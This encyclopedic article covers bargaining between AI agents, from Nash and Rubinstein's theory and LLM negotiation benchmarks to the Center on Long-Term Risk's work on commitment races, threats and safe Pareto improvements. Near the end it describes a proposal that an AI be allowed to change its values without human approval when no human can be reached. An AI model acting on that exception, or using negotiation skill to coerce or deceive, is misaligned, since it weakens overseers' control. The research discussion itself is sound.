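# Bargaining and negotiation between AI agents: benchmarks, cooperation and capability risks

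## What bargaining is and how AI agents do it

Bargaining is the process by which parties who would all gain from an agreement, but who prefer different agreements, try to settle on one. Economists call such a situation a bargaining problem, such as the sale of a house, a wage dispute or a treaty over a shared river. LLM agents now bargain with one another over prices, contracts and shared resources, mostly in simulations and in a few real markets. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over many steps, which in bargaining consist of sending messages and offers. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal.

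Researchers judge these agents largely by a theory that economists developed between 1950 and the 1980s for human buyers and sellers. The theory provides a measure of how well each side did and a proof that even two perfectly competent parties will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both.

### A sale worth $30

Suppose someone would sell a used bicycle for any price from $40 up, and a buyer would pay at most $70. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would still accept. The $30 difference between them is the surplus, the total gain from a sale. At a price of $50, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $20, so the seller's surplus share is one third and the buyer's is two thirds. Each extra dollar on the price moves a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. The total is $30 at any price they agree on, and zero if they don't make a deal.

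Anyone who runs many negotiations therefore has to track both the surplus share and the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate is good only when deals can benefit both parties. If the buyer's limit had been $35, any sale would have left at least one party worse off.

Reservation values depend on outside options, meaning what each party gets or does if they don't reach an agreement. If a dealer has a standing offer of $50 for the bicycle, the seller's reservation value rises to $50, because she has no reason to take less from anyone else. The surplus from selling to this buyer shrinks to $20. The dealer's offer helps the seller even if she never accepts it, because the buyer must now beat it.

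In a sale the only issue is the price, so one party can gain only at the other's expense. With several issues, the parties can enlarge the total by trading one issue against another. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Jack owns a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to himself, and Bill owns a book worth 4 to Jack and 2 to himself. Swapping these gains Bill 8 and Jack 3, each on his own scale. In a bigger trade, Bill gives the book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, and the gains rise to 12 and 5. Negotiation scholars call trading across issues integrative bargaining, and splitting a fixed sum distributive bargaining. To find the better trade, Bill and Jack each have to learn what the other values, which takes a different skill from holding out on price.

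### Nash's answer: maximise the product of the gains

The bundle of four items for three is the one that Nash's theory selects. Write u₁ and u₂ for what an agreement is worth to each party, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

For the bicycle at price p, the product is (p − 40) × (70 − p). It is 200 at a price of $50, peaks at 225 when the price is $55, and falls to zero at $40 and $70. So the solution is $55, and each party gains $15. If the dealer's $50 offer is the seller's no-deal outcome, the peak moves to $60.

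Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that are each hard to reject. The parties should not settle on an agreement if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would choose some agreement from a long list, they should still choose it when other options are removed. The answer should not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction. Only the product rule meets all four. To prove this, the last condition lets us rescale the units so that the agreement with the highest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, since some lottery between it and the point (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical square with one edge on the line where gains sum to 2. By the first two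 conditions, the parties would choose (1, 1) from that square, and by the third, they should still choose it when the points that were never available are removed.

The problem is simpler if Bill's and Jack's numbers are dollar values and they can use cash. The best plan then gives each item to whoever values it more and splits the profit equally. Jack gets the book, Bill gets the pen, toy and knife, and the other items stay with their owners. Bill then pays Jack $9, so each gains $9, for a total of $18 compared with $17 from barter.

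Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Because of these assumptions, his solution is useful for judging how even a deal is but predicts the outcome of real bargaining poorly.

### Rubinstein's answer: the impatient party gets less

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash left out. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer. They take turns this way until one accepts. Players lose by waiting. In the most common version, each player has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of waiting, so a player with a δ of 1 is perfectly patient.

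Let x be the seller's share when the seller proposes, and y the buyer's share when the buyer proposes. A buyer who refuses can get y one round later, which is worth δ_b × y today, so the seller has to leave the buyer that much and no more: x = 1 − δ_b × y. The same reasoning from the buyer's side gives y = 1 − δ_s × x. Put together, they yield

x = (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s × δ_b).

If both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller moves first, the seller gets 53% of the surplus and the bicycle sells for about $55.80. The price drops to about $50.70 if the seller's factor is 0.8 instead, and rises to about $61.40 if only the buyer's is 0.8. The more patient party can threaten to wait, and in this model both parties can foresee the result of that threat, so they agree in the first round. As both players approach perfect patience, the advantage of moving first disappears and the price approaches Nash's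 $55. Rubinstein also treated the case in which each round costs a player a fixed sum. In that case, if the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other player's, the first proposer gets the entire surplus.

Patience does seem to help bargainers in practice. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite a study by Backus and co-authors of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on language models in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with full knowledge of each other's values, and the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the seller's cost varied, as Rubinstein's formula requires. When they told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly,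 the prices shifted and the discount factor they inferred from those prices fell. The constant share is weak evidence for strategic reasoning, since a model that always split the difference by rule of thumb would produce it too. The response to the "busy" instruction is stronger evidence, though following an instruction to settle for a slightly worse price takes little reasoning.

### Why parties miss deals that both would want

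Real parties strike, sue and walk away from negotiations, which never happens in Rubinstein's model. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) traces this waste to private information, meaning facts that one party knows and the other does not, such as a reservation value. A seller who would take $40 has an incentive to act as if she needed $55, just as a buyer who would pay $70 has an incentive to act as if his limit were $50. Each knows this about the other, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

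Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure leads to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result applies to one seller and one buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows their own value and regards the other's as a random draw from some range. The two ranges overlap, so neither party can be certain in advance that a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties are risk-neutral and may refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidises them.

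"Procedure" here includes any bargaining game, however many rounds or messages it involves. For any equilibrium of such a game (a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone), one can construct an equivalent scheme in which both parties report their true values to a broker, who decides the outcome. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore had to rule out only these honest schemes to rule out all other procedures.

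A broker can make truth-telling the best policy for both the buyer and the seller, whatever the other reports, but would lose money on the bicycle by doing so. The broker would pay the seller the buyer's reported value, $70, and charge the buyer the seller's reported value, $40. Each party would then gain the entire $30 difference between their values, but someone would have to cover the broker's $30 loss. Entry fees could not be set high enough to recover it, because a seller with a very high value or a buyer with a very low one expects to gain little from the scheme and would stay away.

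The size of the loss depends on the case. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple procedure that economists now call a double auction. Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no sale. When the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium with linear strategies in which the seller asks for ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔v + 1/12. Over most of the range where a sale is possible, the seller exaggerates and the buyer understates, because a bolder price improves the terms of a sale, though it also makes a sale less likely. As a result, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least ¼.

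If the scale is widened to $0 to $100, the bicycle still sells. The seller asks $51.67, the buyer bids $55, and they trade at $53.33. A buyer who valued it at $60 would bid $48.33, so there would be no sale and a surplus of $20 would be lost.

Averaged over all pairs of values, perfect trading would yield expected gains of 1/6. The double auction yields 9/64, or 84% of that. It misses about 44% of the deals worth making, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this example no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average. The example favours the auction, however. The same auction has many other equilibria, and *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) found that for most beliefs traders might hold about each other, the auction loses more of the possible gains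 than it has to.

Ausubel and his co-authors point out that when the bid falls short of the asking price, the two sealed prices often reveal that a deal would have profited both sides, yet the rules still require them to leave. If the parties could not commit to leaving, they would be tempted to try again, and if they expected a second try, they would bid differently in the first. Even this limited efficiency therefore depends on credible commitment, which means binding one's future conduct in a way the other party has good reason to believe.

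Several of the theorem's conditions can fail in practice, and then the loss may shrink or disappear. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's is above it, a fixed price of $50 always works. Full efficiency may also be possible when the two values are correlated or, as *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows, when the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. Competition reduces the loss quickly, since the inefficiency in a market with m buyers and m sellers falls in proportion to 1/m². Greater bargaining skill does not reduce the loss, because the loss comes from the parties' incentives and the proof already assumes that both bargain flawlessly. A pair of less skilled or more candid agents can in principle do better together than two experts, since an agent that reveals its limit gives up its own share of the surplus but allows the deal to go through.

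### The parts of an LLM negotiator

An LLM agent starts from a written prompt that stands in for the principal's instructions. In their prompt, Deng and colleagues told the model that it was selling an item, gave it a minimum acceptable price, and described it as "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". Before each move, the agent wrote out its strategy in parentheses, which the software removed before passing the message on. Each message had to be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer, or an end to the conversation.

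In one sample run, the seller's cost was $1,000 and the buyer's value was $1,100, which left only $100 to bargain over. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500 after the buyer flatly rejected the first price. The buyer countered at $1,000, which the seller refused because it only equalled its cost. The buyer then offered $1,050. The seller noted in its private passage that this was acceptable but that it might get more, and asked for $1,200. They eventually reached a deal.

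Bergemann and colleagues built a fuller version that separates offers from conversation. If an agent writes that a similar bicycle sold for $45 last week, it can be unclear whether it is making an offer, raising an idea or quoting the market. Agents in the simulator can send any message they like, but a price counts only when they submit it through a separate "make offer" command, which the other side formally accepts or rejects. Other commands let an agent look up past market prices, wait, or quit without a deal. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer opens, and they alternate for at most ten rounds, reasoning privately before each turn. Because each offer and acceptance is a discrete event, a program can compute surplus shares and deal rates over thousands of negotiations without anyone interpreting the transcripts. The reservation values vary from run to run, and in about 35% of the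 scenarios no worthwhile deal exists, so the agents also have to recognise when to quit.

Both designs add bargaining instructions to the prompt, so their scores reflect the model and its instructions together. In early trials by Deng and colleagues, agents treated the minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it, so the team added repeated reminders that the limit was absolute. Bergemann and colleagues required the agent to calculate its own gain before committing to a price, and included advice from negotiation experts to open boldly and concede slowly. The role of instructions matters more to a principal using an AI agent than to one using a human broker, who would not need to be reminded to avoid a loss.

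### Negotiating software before language models

Negotiation became a major subject of AI research in the early 1990s, according to the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch in the programme of a 2025 summit held by the Program on Negotiation (2025), a Harvard-based research group. The best-known competition in the field is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which ran at the large AI conferences. Entrants write programs that bargain over several issues at once, and a utility function fixed in advance assigns a number to every possible outcome. Traditionally, the programs exchange structured proposals and don't use natural language. From 2017 to 2021, Johnathan Mell ran a Human Agent League within the competition, where programs negotiated with people on an online platform and emotion and trust became factors. ANAC's programs had exact goals and a short list of legal moves,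 whereas an LLM agent gets its goals in ordinary prose. It can also use prose to argue, flatter or bluff, and can fall for its opponent's arguments.

### Four views of what to do about it

Researchers disagree about how to approach these agents. Some hold that bargaining between AIs needs its own research area, because even very capable agents could make incompatible commitments or carry out threats, doing far more harm than a lost sale would. Others would rather study agents' dispositions than the bargaining games they play, because they think those dispositions matter in every game an agent enters. Many economists and developers treat negotiation as an ordinary commercial skill, to be measured and improved like any other. Those who urge caution reply that the skills that help an agent get a good price also help it coerce and deceive, so training agents to negotiate may make them more dangerous.

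## The case for AI bargaining as a research area of its own

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that works on the risk of astronomical suffering from advanced AI, want bargaining between AIs to be its own field of research. They use "bargaining" broadly. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni applies the term to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, diplomacy between national AI projects and negotiations over norms for settling space.

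The argument starts with the size of the possible losses. Jesse Clifton warned in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

Alignment, getting an AI to try to do what its developers want, would not remove this danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both saw nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to fighting one, yet they came close to war. Two AIs that faithfully serve different developers could likewise come close to a conflict that neither developer wants, and the center argues that even very capable AIs could lock themselves into incompatible demands.

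To explain why rational parties fight, Clifton drew on three reasons for war that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. States may be unable to commit to a peace settlement, they may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they may want something that they cannot divide. Clifton thought indivisibility a weak explanation, because states can instead divide the chance of getting what they want. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100, one of them would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would cause each side losses worth 20. If they fight, the stronger country can expect to gain 40 and the weaker 20. If they both trust a simulator that reproduces those odds, and give the territory to the simulated winner, the stronger can expect 60 and the weaker 40.

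Clifton's agenda overlaps with a broader field, cooperative AI, which studies how to design AI systems whose interactions benefit everyone involved. Allan Dafoe and colleagues surveyed that field in the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) draws on both works to explain bargaining failure. CLR focuses more narrowly on bargaining problems and catastrophic outcomes.

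### Commitments that the other side can check

A human negotiator who swears never to take less than 60% may be bluffing. An AI might be able to show that it isn't bluffing by handing the negotiation to a successor whose instructions the other side can audit. It could also commit to cooperate only with agents that have made the same commitment. Clifton expected these abilities, along with AIs' abilities to modify themselves and to model one another, to change bargaining qualitatively.

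Commitments can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Clifton, using Daniel Kokotajlo's term, called the rush to commit first a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version with two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done.

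If others can see that an AI will drop its demand when it finds that the other side has locked in an incompatible one, they have a reason to lock in high demands against it. Each AI may therefore prefer to stay inflexible rather than back down when demands conflict.

More transparency between bargainers could help or hurt. As Clifton noted, a country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device under construction, but a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), cites Dafoe and colleagues for the worry that AIs able to inspect one another would find aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. CLR therefore wants differential progress, with cooperative forms of commitment advancing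 ahead of aggressive ones.

### Programs that read each other

The simplest model of agents that can inspect each other is the program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. The Effective Altruism Foundation's online version of Clifton's agenda illustrates the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Clifton's payoffs, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so players who cannot make binding commitments end up with −2 each.

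Tennenholtz's program compares its source code with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ. When both players submit it, each gets −1. If one player submits a different program, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so they can cooperate in a single round without relying on a court or reputation.

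A bargaining problem has several agreements to aim for, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious choice. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and they get nothing if they don't meet.

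An assistant could submit a program that asks for its favourite slot but gives way to an opponent whose code never gives way. If each assistant thinks the other has probably submitted a program like that, each does best to submit "always my slot". Both programs then insist on their own slots, and no meeting takes place. This is miscoordination, in which parties lock in demands that cannot all be met. It happens even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because each assistant has to guess what the other will submit when choosing its own program.

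### Before and after time T

Players in a program game choose once, at the same time, but real agents might commit at different times, in stages, and with incomplete knowledge of each other. The model DiGiovanni published in June 2026 allows for all three.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each will eventually commit to a bargaining procedure, called a program. The program uses information about the other agent's program and the situation to determine what its owner will demand or offer, and what its owner will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Time T is when both agents first know exactly which program the other has committed to.

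After T, Alice and Bob credibly report their demands and their plans for a breakdown. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If the demands are incompatible, such as when Alice has locked in 50% and Bob 70%, each carries out their breakdown plan. In DiGiovanni's sample program, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50%, and fights if they disagree. She would take the whole resource from a program that always yields, and would fight one that never accepts less than 70%.

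Before T, the agents try to shape each other's incentives. At any moment an agent can credibly commit to some constraint on the program it will use. It can commit to a complete program or make a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than 50%. It can also commit indirectly. For example, Alice might delegate her remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or put norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. Partial commitments let her settle some points early while she keeps thinking about the rest.

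Instead of committing, an agent can open or close an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it learns what the other has committed to. Refusing this information can help an agent. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects it to influence her. Alice can close her channel to try to show him that his demand can't influence her. This is risky because Bob might try the same thing. An agent can also use the time before committing to think through strategies or develop better ways to commit.

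DiGiovanni notes that the model assumes every commitment is fully credible, there is no private information, and only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no part. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, such as whether to train AIs to be cooperative. Leaving out private information is a large omission, since it causes the waste that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. DiGiovanni does not expect including it to change which remedies look most promising, but has not derived this from the model. But the model also avoids the usual assumption that agents predict each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium, so it allows two competent agents to end up in a fight.

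### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's main proposal for limiting such fights is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. To recognise one, the parties have to know what would happen otherwise, and they often disagree about that. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is better than a crash, but a driver who is sure the other will swerve has no reason to accept the toss.

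An SPI avoids this disagreement because it leaves no party worse off whatever strategies they started with. Let p be the list of programs that the parties would otherwise use, and let uᵢ(p) be what party i gets from them. A rule f, which turns each list of programs into a new one, is an SPI if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in a set P,

with a strict gain for someone in at least one case. As the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the usual approach, the agents make conflict less costly but commit to bargain as if it cost the same as before. The simulated war over a territory is one example, and CLR cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

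**Surrogate goals** are SPIs for dealing with threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which recommends that an agent adopt an additional, "meaningless" goal to draw threats away from its other goals.

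Suppose a threatener demands 30 from a target that gives in 60% of the time. When the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 100 while the threatener loses 5. On average, the threatener gains 16 and the target loses 58. Now suppose the target sends a representative that hates having a certain rock painted blue. The representative gives in to threats against the rock exactly as often as the target would have given in to the original threat. If the threatener loses only 4 by painting the rock, it will prefer to threaten the rock, because its average gain rises to 16.4. The target's average loss falls to 18, because painting the rock doesn't harm the target.

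The surrogate threat has to be slightly cheaper for the threatener, and this weakens the target's position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the effect with Nash's solution. Let T be what a threat would cost the target if carried out, C what it would cost the threatener, and α, between 0 and 1, how credible it is. If the target pays R to avoid the threat, the product of the two gains is

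(αT − R) × (αC + R),

which is largest when R = α(T − C)/2. Reducing C from 5 to 4 therefore raises the payment by at most half a unit, a small price for avoiding a loss of 100.

In practice the parties may struggle to set the discount, because they usually lack perfect knowledge of how attractive the different threats are (Baumann, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*). The Effective Altruism Foundation adds that advanced AIs are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so a threatener may doubt that the surrogate goal is real. An agent might also protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate goal, and so on, conceding a little more each time.

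**Renegotiation programs.** DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) from programs that can renegotiate when bargaining fails. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and first checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If it can't, the first program runs its default. If it can, the first program computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the default outcome.

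The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs, A and B, negotiating over which values to instil in a powerful successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. For illustration, suppose each percentage point is worth 1, the device leaves each side with −100, and an ordinary struggle for control, without the device, leaves each with 10.

| Programs submitted | Demands of A and B | Result | A gets | B gets |
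|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one can renegotiate | 50% and 80% | Doomsday device | −100 | −100 |
| Both can, and both propose a struggle without the device | 50% and 80% | Ordinary struggle | 10 | 10 |

The demands still add up to 130%, and neither AI has accepted the other's view of a fair split. They have agreed only to leave out the device. If just one of them can renegotiate, it does no worse than it would with its default. An ordinary struggle is still a poor result, since it gives the two AIs 20 in total, and any deal would have given them 100.

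### Whether milder conflict invites higher demands

Like insurance, an SPI may encourage risk-taking by making a breakdown less harmful. Suppose A must choose between insisting on 50% and settling for 20%, and thinks there is a chance q that B will insist on 80%. If a clash sets off the device, insisting is worth 50(1 − q) − 100q to A, which is more than 20 only when q is below 20%. If a clash leads to the ordinary struggle, insisting is worth 50(1 − q) + 10q, which is more than 20 whenever q is below 75%.

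If A puts q at 50%, it would therefore have settled under the old arrangement but holds out under the new one. If B insists, it gets 10 instead of 80. The SPI was safe for any given pair of programs, but its availability changed which program A chose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replies that B should take part only if doing so does not raise A's demand. Under this condition, which CLR calls participation independence, A demands the same as it would have if B had stayed out. The condition holds when agents submit their programs simultaneously, as in the 2024 paper, because A cannot react to B's choice. But A could still inflate its demand because it expects B to take part. For example, A might demand 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that B would stay out. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out too. CLR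 has not settled whether agents would need the stricter condition, or how AI developers could satisfy either one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead improve the other outcomes along with the clash, in proportions that leave the parties' incentives unchanged. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's established territory, but international outrage makes this a worse choice whatever the other country does, so by default neither does.

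The countries play a "token game" before acting. Each privately writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance which real actions, or lottery over actions, will follow each combination. These lotteries can include outcomes that the countries would not reach by themselves. For example, if both claim the whole seaway, one by navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than in any default outcome. By setting the odds, the countries can turn each default payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

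| Choices | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the case of two navies, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an equal chance of war and joint control. In both games, a country should choose the navy if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is below 3/13, or about 23%. The token game therefore gives neither country more reason to choose the navy. The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which is plausible, though people may not always do so. A court or the threat of a lost reputation can enforce promises that outsiders can check afterwards, so the countries don't need to read each other's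 minds or code.

A follow-up, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), lets players make payments to each other and to outsiders. In its version of Chicken, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. Two drivers who swerve get 3 each, and a crash gives each −9. The total is 6 unless they crash. The drivers play a token game and promise that if both choose "dare", they will take a harmless outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay an investor 24. This leaves each driver with −9, the same as in a crash. An investor who thinks each will dare one time in six values this promise at 24/36, or ⅔. The drivers sell it in advance and split the price. The sale raises all their payoffs in the token game by the same amount, so they gain but have no reason to play differently.

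Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs more often than earlier methods, and with larger gains. Results from random payoffs are weak evidence of how often real disputes allow an SPI, and the payment schemes assume that players can transfer value without loss or budget limits.

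### Why each party would agree to take part

In the same experiments, however, payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use. In the doomsday example, A might propose a struggle on equal terms and B one that favours B. Since their proposals would not match, B would trigger the device after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. It could recreate the dispute that SPIs are meant to make less harmful.

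DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a rule chosen in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each party's minimum is the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient agreement, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, the efficient agreements are slots 1 and 2, and each principal's lowest payoff from them is 1. Two stubborn assistants would then do at least as well as meeting in slot 3. An agent can offer this fallback without rewarding stubbornness, because the other side gets no more from it than it would have got by giving in completely.

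An agent might still worry that others will bargain harder against it if they see that it is willing to renegotiate. The proof assumes that agents do not expect this. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends the assumption by supposing that the agent offers its fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder against SPI users. An opponent that bargained harder would lose the fallback, and therefore its reason to bargain harder. But opponents may rely on cruder information, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against every agent that does.

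CLR also acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm invites exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but CLR has not yet formally confirmed it. The result also depends on the demanding assumption that agents can verify what their opponents would have done in response to different programs. The proof shows that idealised agents could participate willingly, but until researchers relax these assumptions, it gives limited reason to expect the same of real agents.

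### The gap that Oesterheld identified

Oesterheld pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs, which the Center on Long-Term Risk restates in its agenda. The original theory compares giving representatives their principals' true goals with jointly giving them altered goals. An SPI is at least as good as the true goals however the representatives play. But principals could also give other instructions. For instance, the target of a threat might order its representative never to give in. If that order would serve the target better than either set of goals, the surrogate goal's advantage over the true goals is not a reason to adopt it.

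The set P in the definition may be too small. One reply is to look for an SPI that works for every possible program, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. An agent that prefers never to give in can make that policy the default inside a renegotiation program and still avoid the worst form of conflict. This solves the problem only if agents would choose the renegotiating version in advance, which depends on their beliefs about punishment.

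Oesterheld also suggests that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments. A representative that really cares about the surrogate goal loses something when threats against that goal are carried out, so it has a reason not to provoke them. If the agent fixed its demands first, it would set them knowing that a failed negotiation would no longer hurt it.

### How the option could be lost, and what CLR plans

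If SPIs benefit everyone, advanced AIs may well discover and use them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is likely, but not likely enough to ignore the problem, because a single conflict could be catastrophic. It fears that early AIs or their human overseers will make SPIs impossible to use before anyone has thought the decision through.

They could do so by removing other parties' incentives to take part. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, an AI that first locks in a tough demand can no longer use one effectively. They could also make an SPI impossible to implement. CLR imagines developers who, for safety, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody could give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have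 avoided this by allowing the AI to adopt surrogate goals without approval when no human can be reached. Such an exception would need careful drafting because it lets an AI change its values without oversight, though CLR considers the added risk minimal.

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for CLR has three workstreams. In the first, CLR will test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, misunderstand what an SPI is, or rush into high-stakes decisions without looking for alternatives. The tests will begin with chats and move on to negotiations in which LLM agents delegate to other agents. CLR also wants to see whether simple measures, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs, improve its behaviour. It expects clear failures to be rare, perhaps limited to a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to later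 ones. Training against the failures could backfire if it made models delay commitments that would have supported an SPI.

The second workstream is conceptual. CLR wants to know when agents would individually choose an SPI, and which decisions in AI development might prevent them from doing so. It hopes to use the results to produce a checklist of warning signs and to make the case to technical staff at AI companies for precautions that take little effort.

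CLR hopes to hand some of the remaining theory to AI research assistants, and its third workstream prepares for this. In April 2026, it found current models useful for some tasks but mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context. CLR is building a benchmark to track which tasks it can delegate, and plans to keep it in-house by default. The tasks include finding and fixing mistakes in theoretical claims about SPIs, and reproducing unpublished CLR results.

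## The case for studying the traits of agents instead of bargaining games

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to put models into simulated negotiations and watch for dangerous commitments. Cecilia Tilli doubts that such simulations can show how advanced agents will behave in real disputes. She makes her case in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. She agrees that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic even among aligned agents, but she would measure the agents' traits, such as trustworthiness or spite, instead of how they play particular games. Her examples of such games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Tragedy of the Commons, in which users of a shared resource each gain by taking more until they ruin it. Most of her objections also apply to simulated negotiations.

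### What a simulated game can hide

A simple game is easy to score but differs a lot from the situations that matter. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent picks one of two moves, whereas a supply contract may have dozens of terms and affect years of future business. Adding that detail to the simulation makes the agent's behavior harder to interpret, because an agent that walks away from a complicated deal may be uncooperative or may have lost track of the terms.

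Wording can also sway the results. Tilli cites a 2023 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who presented games in different settings, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and showed little grasp of the games' structure, while GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 understood the structure better.

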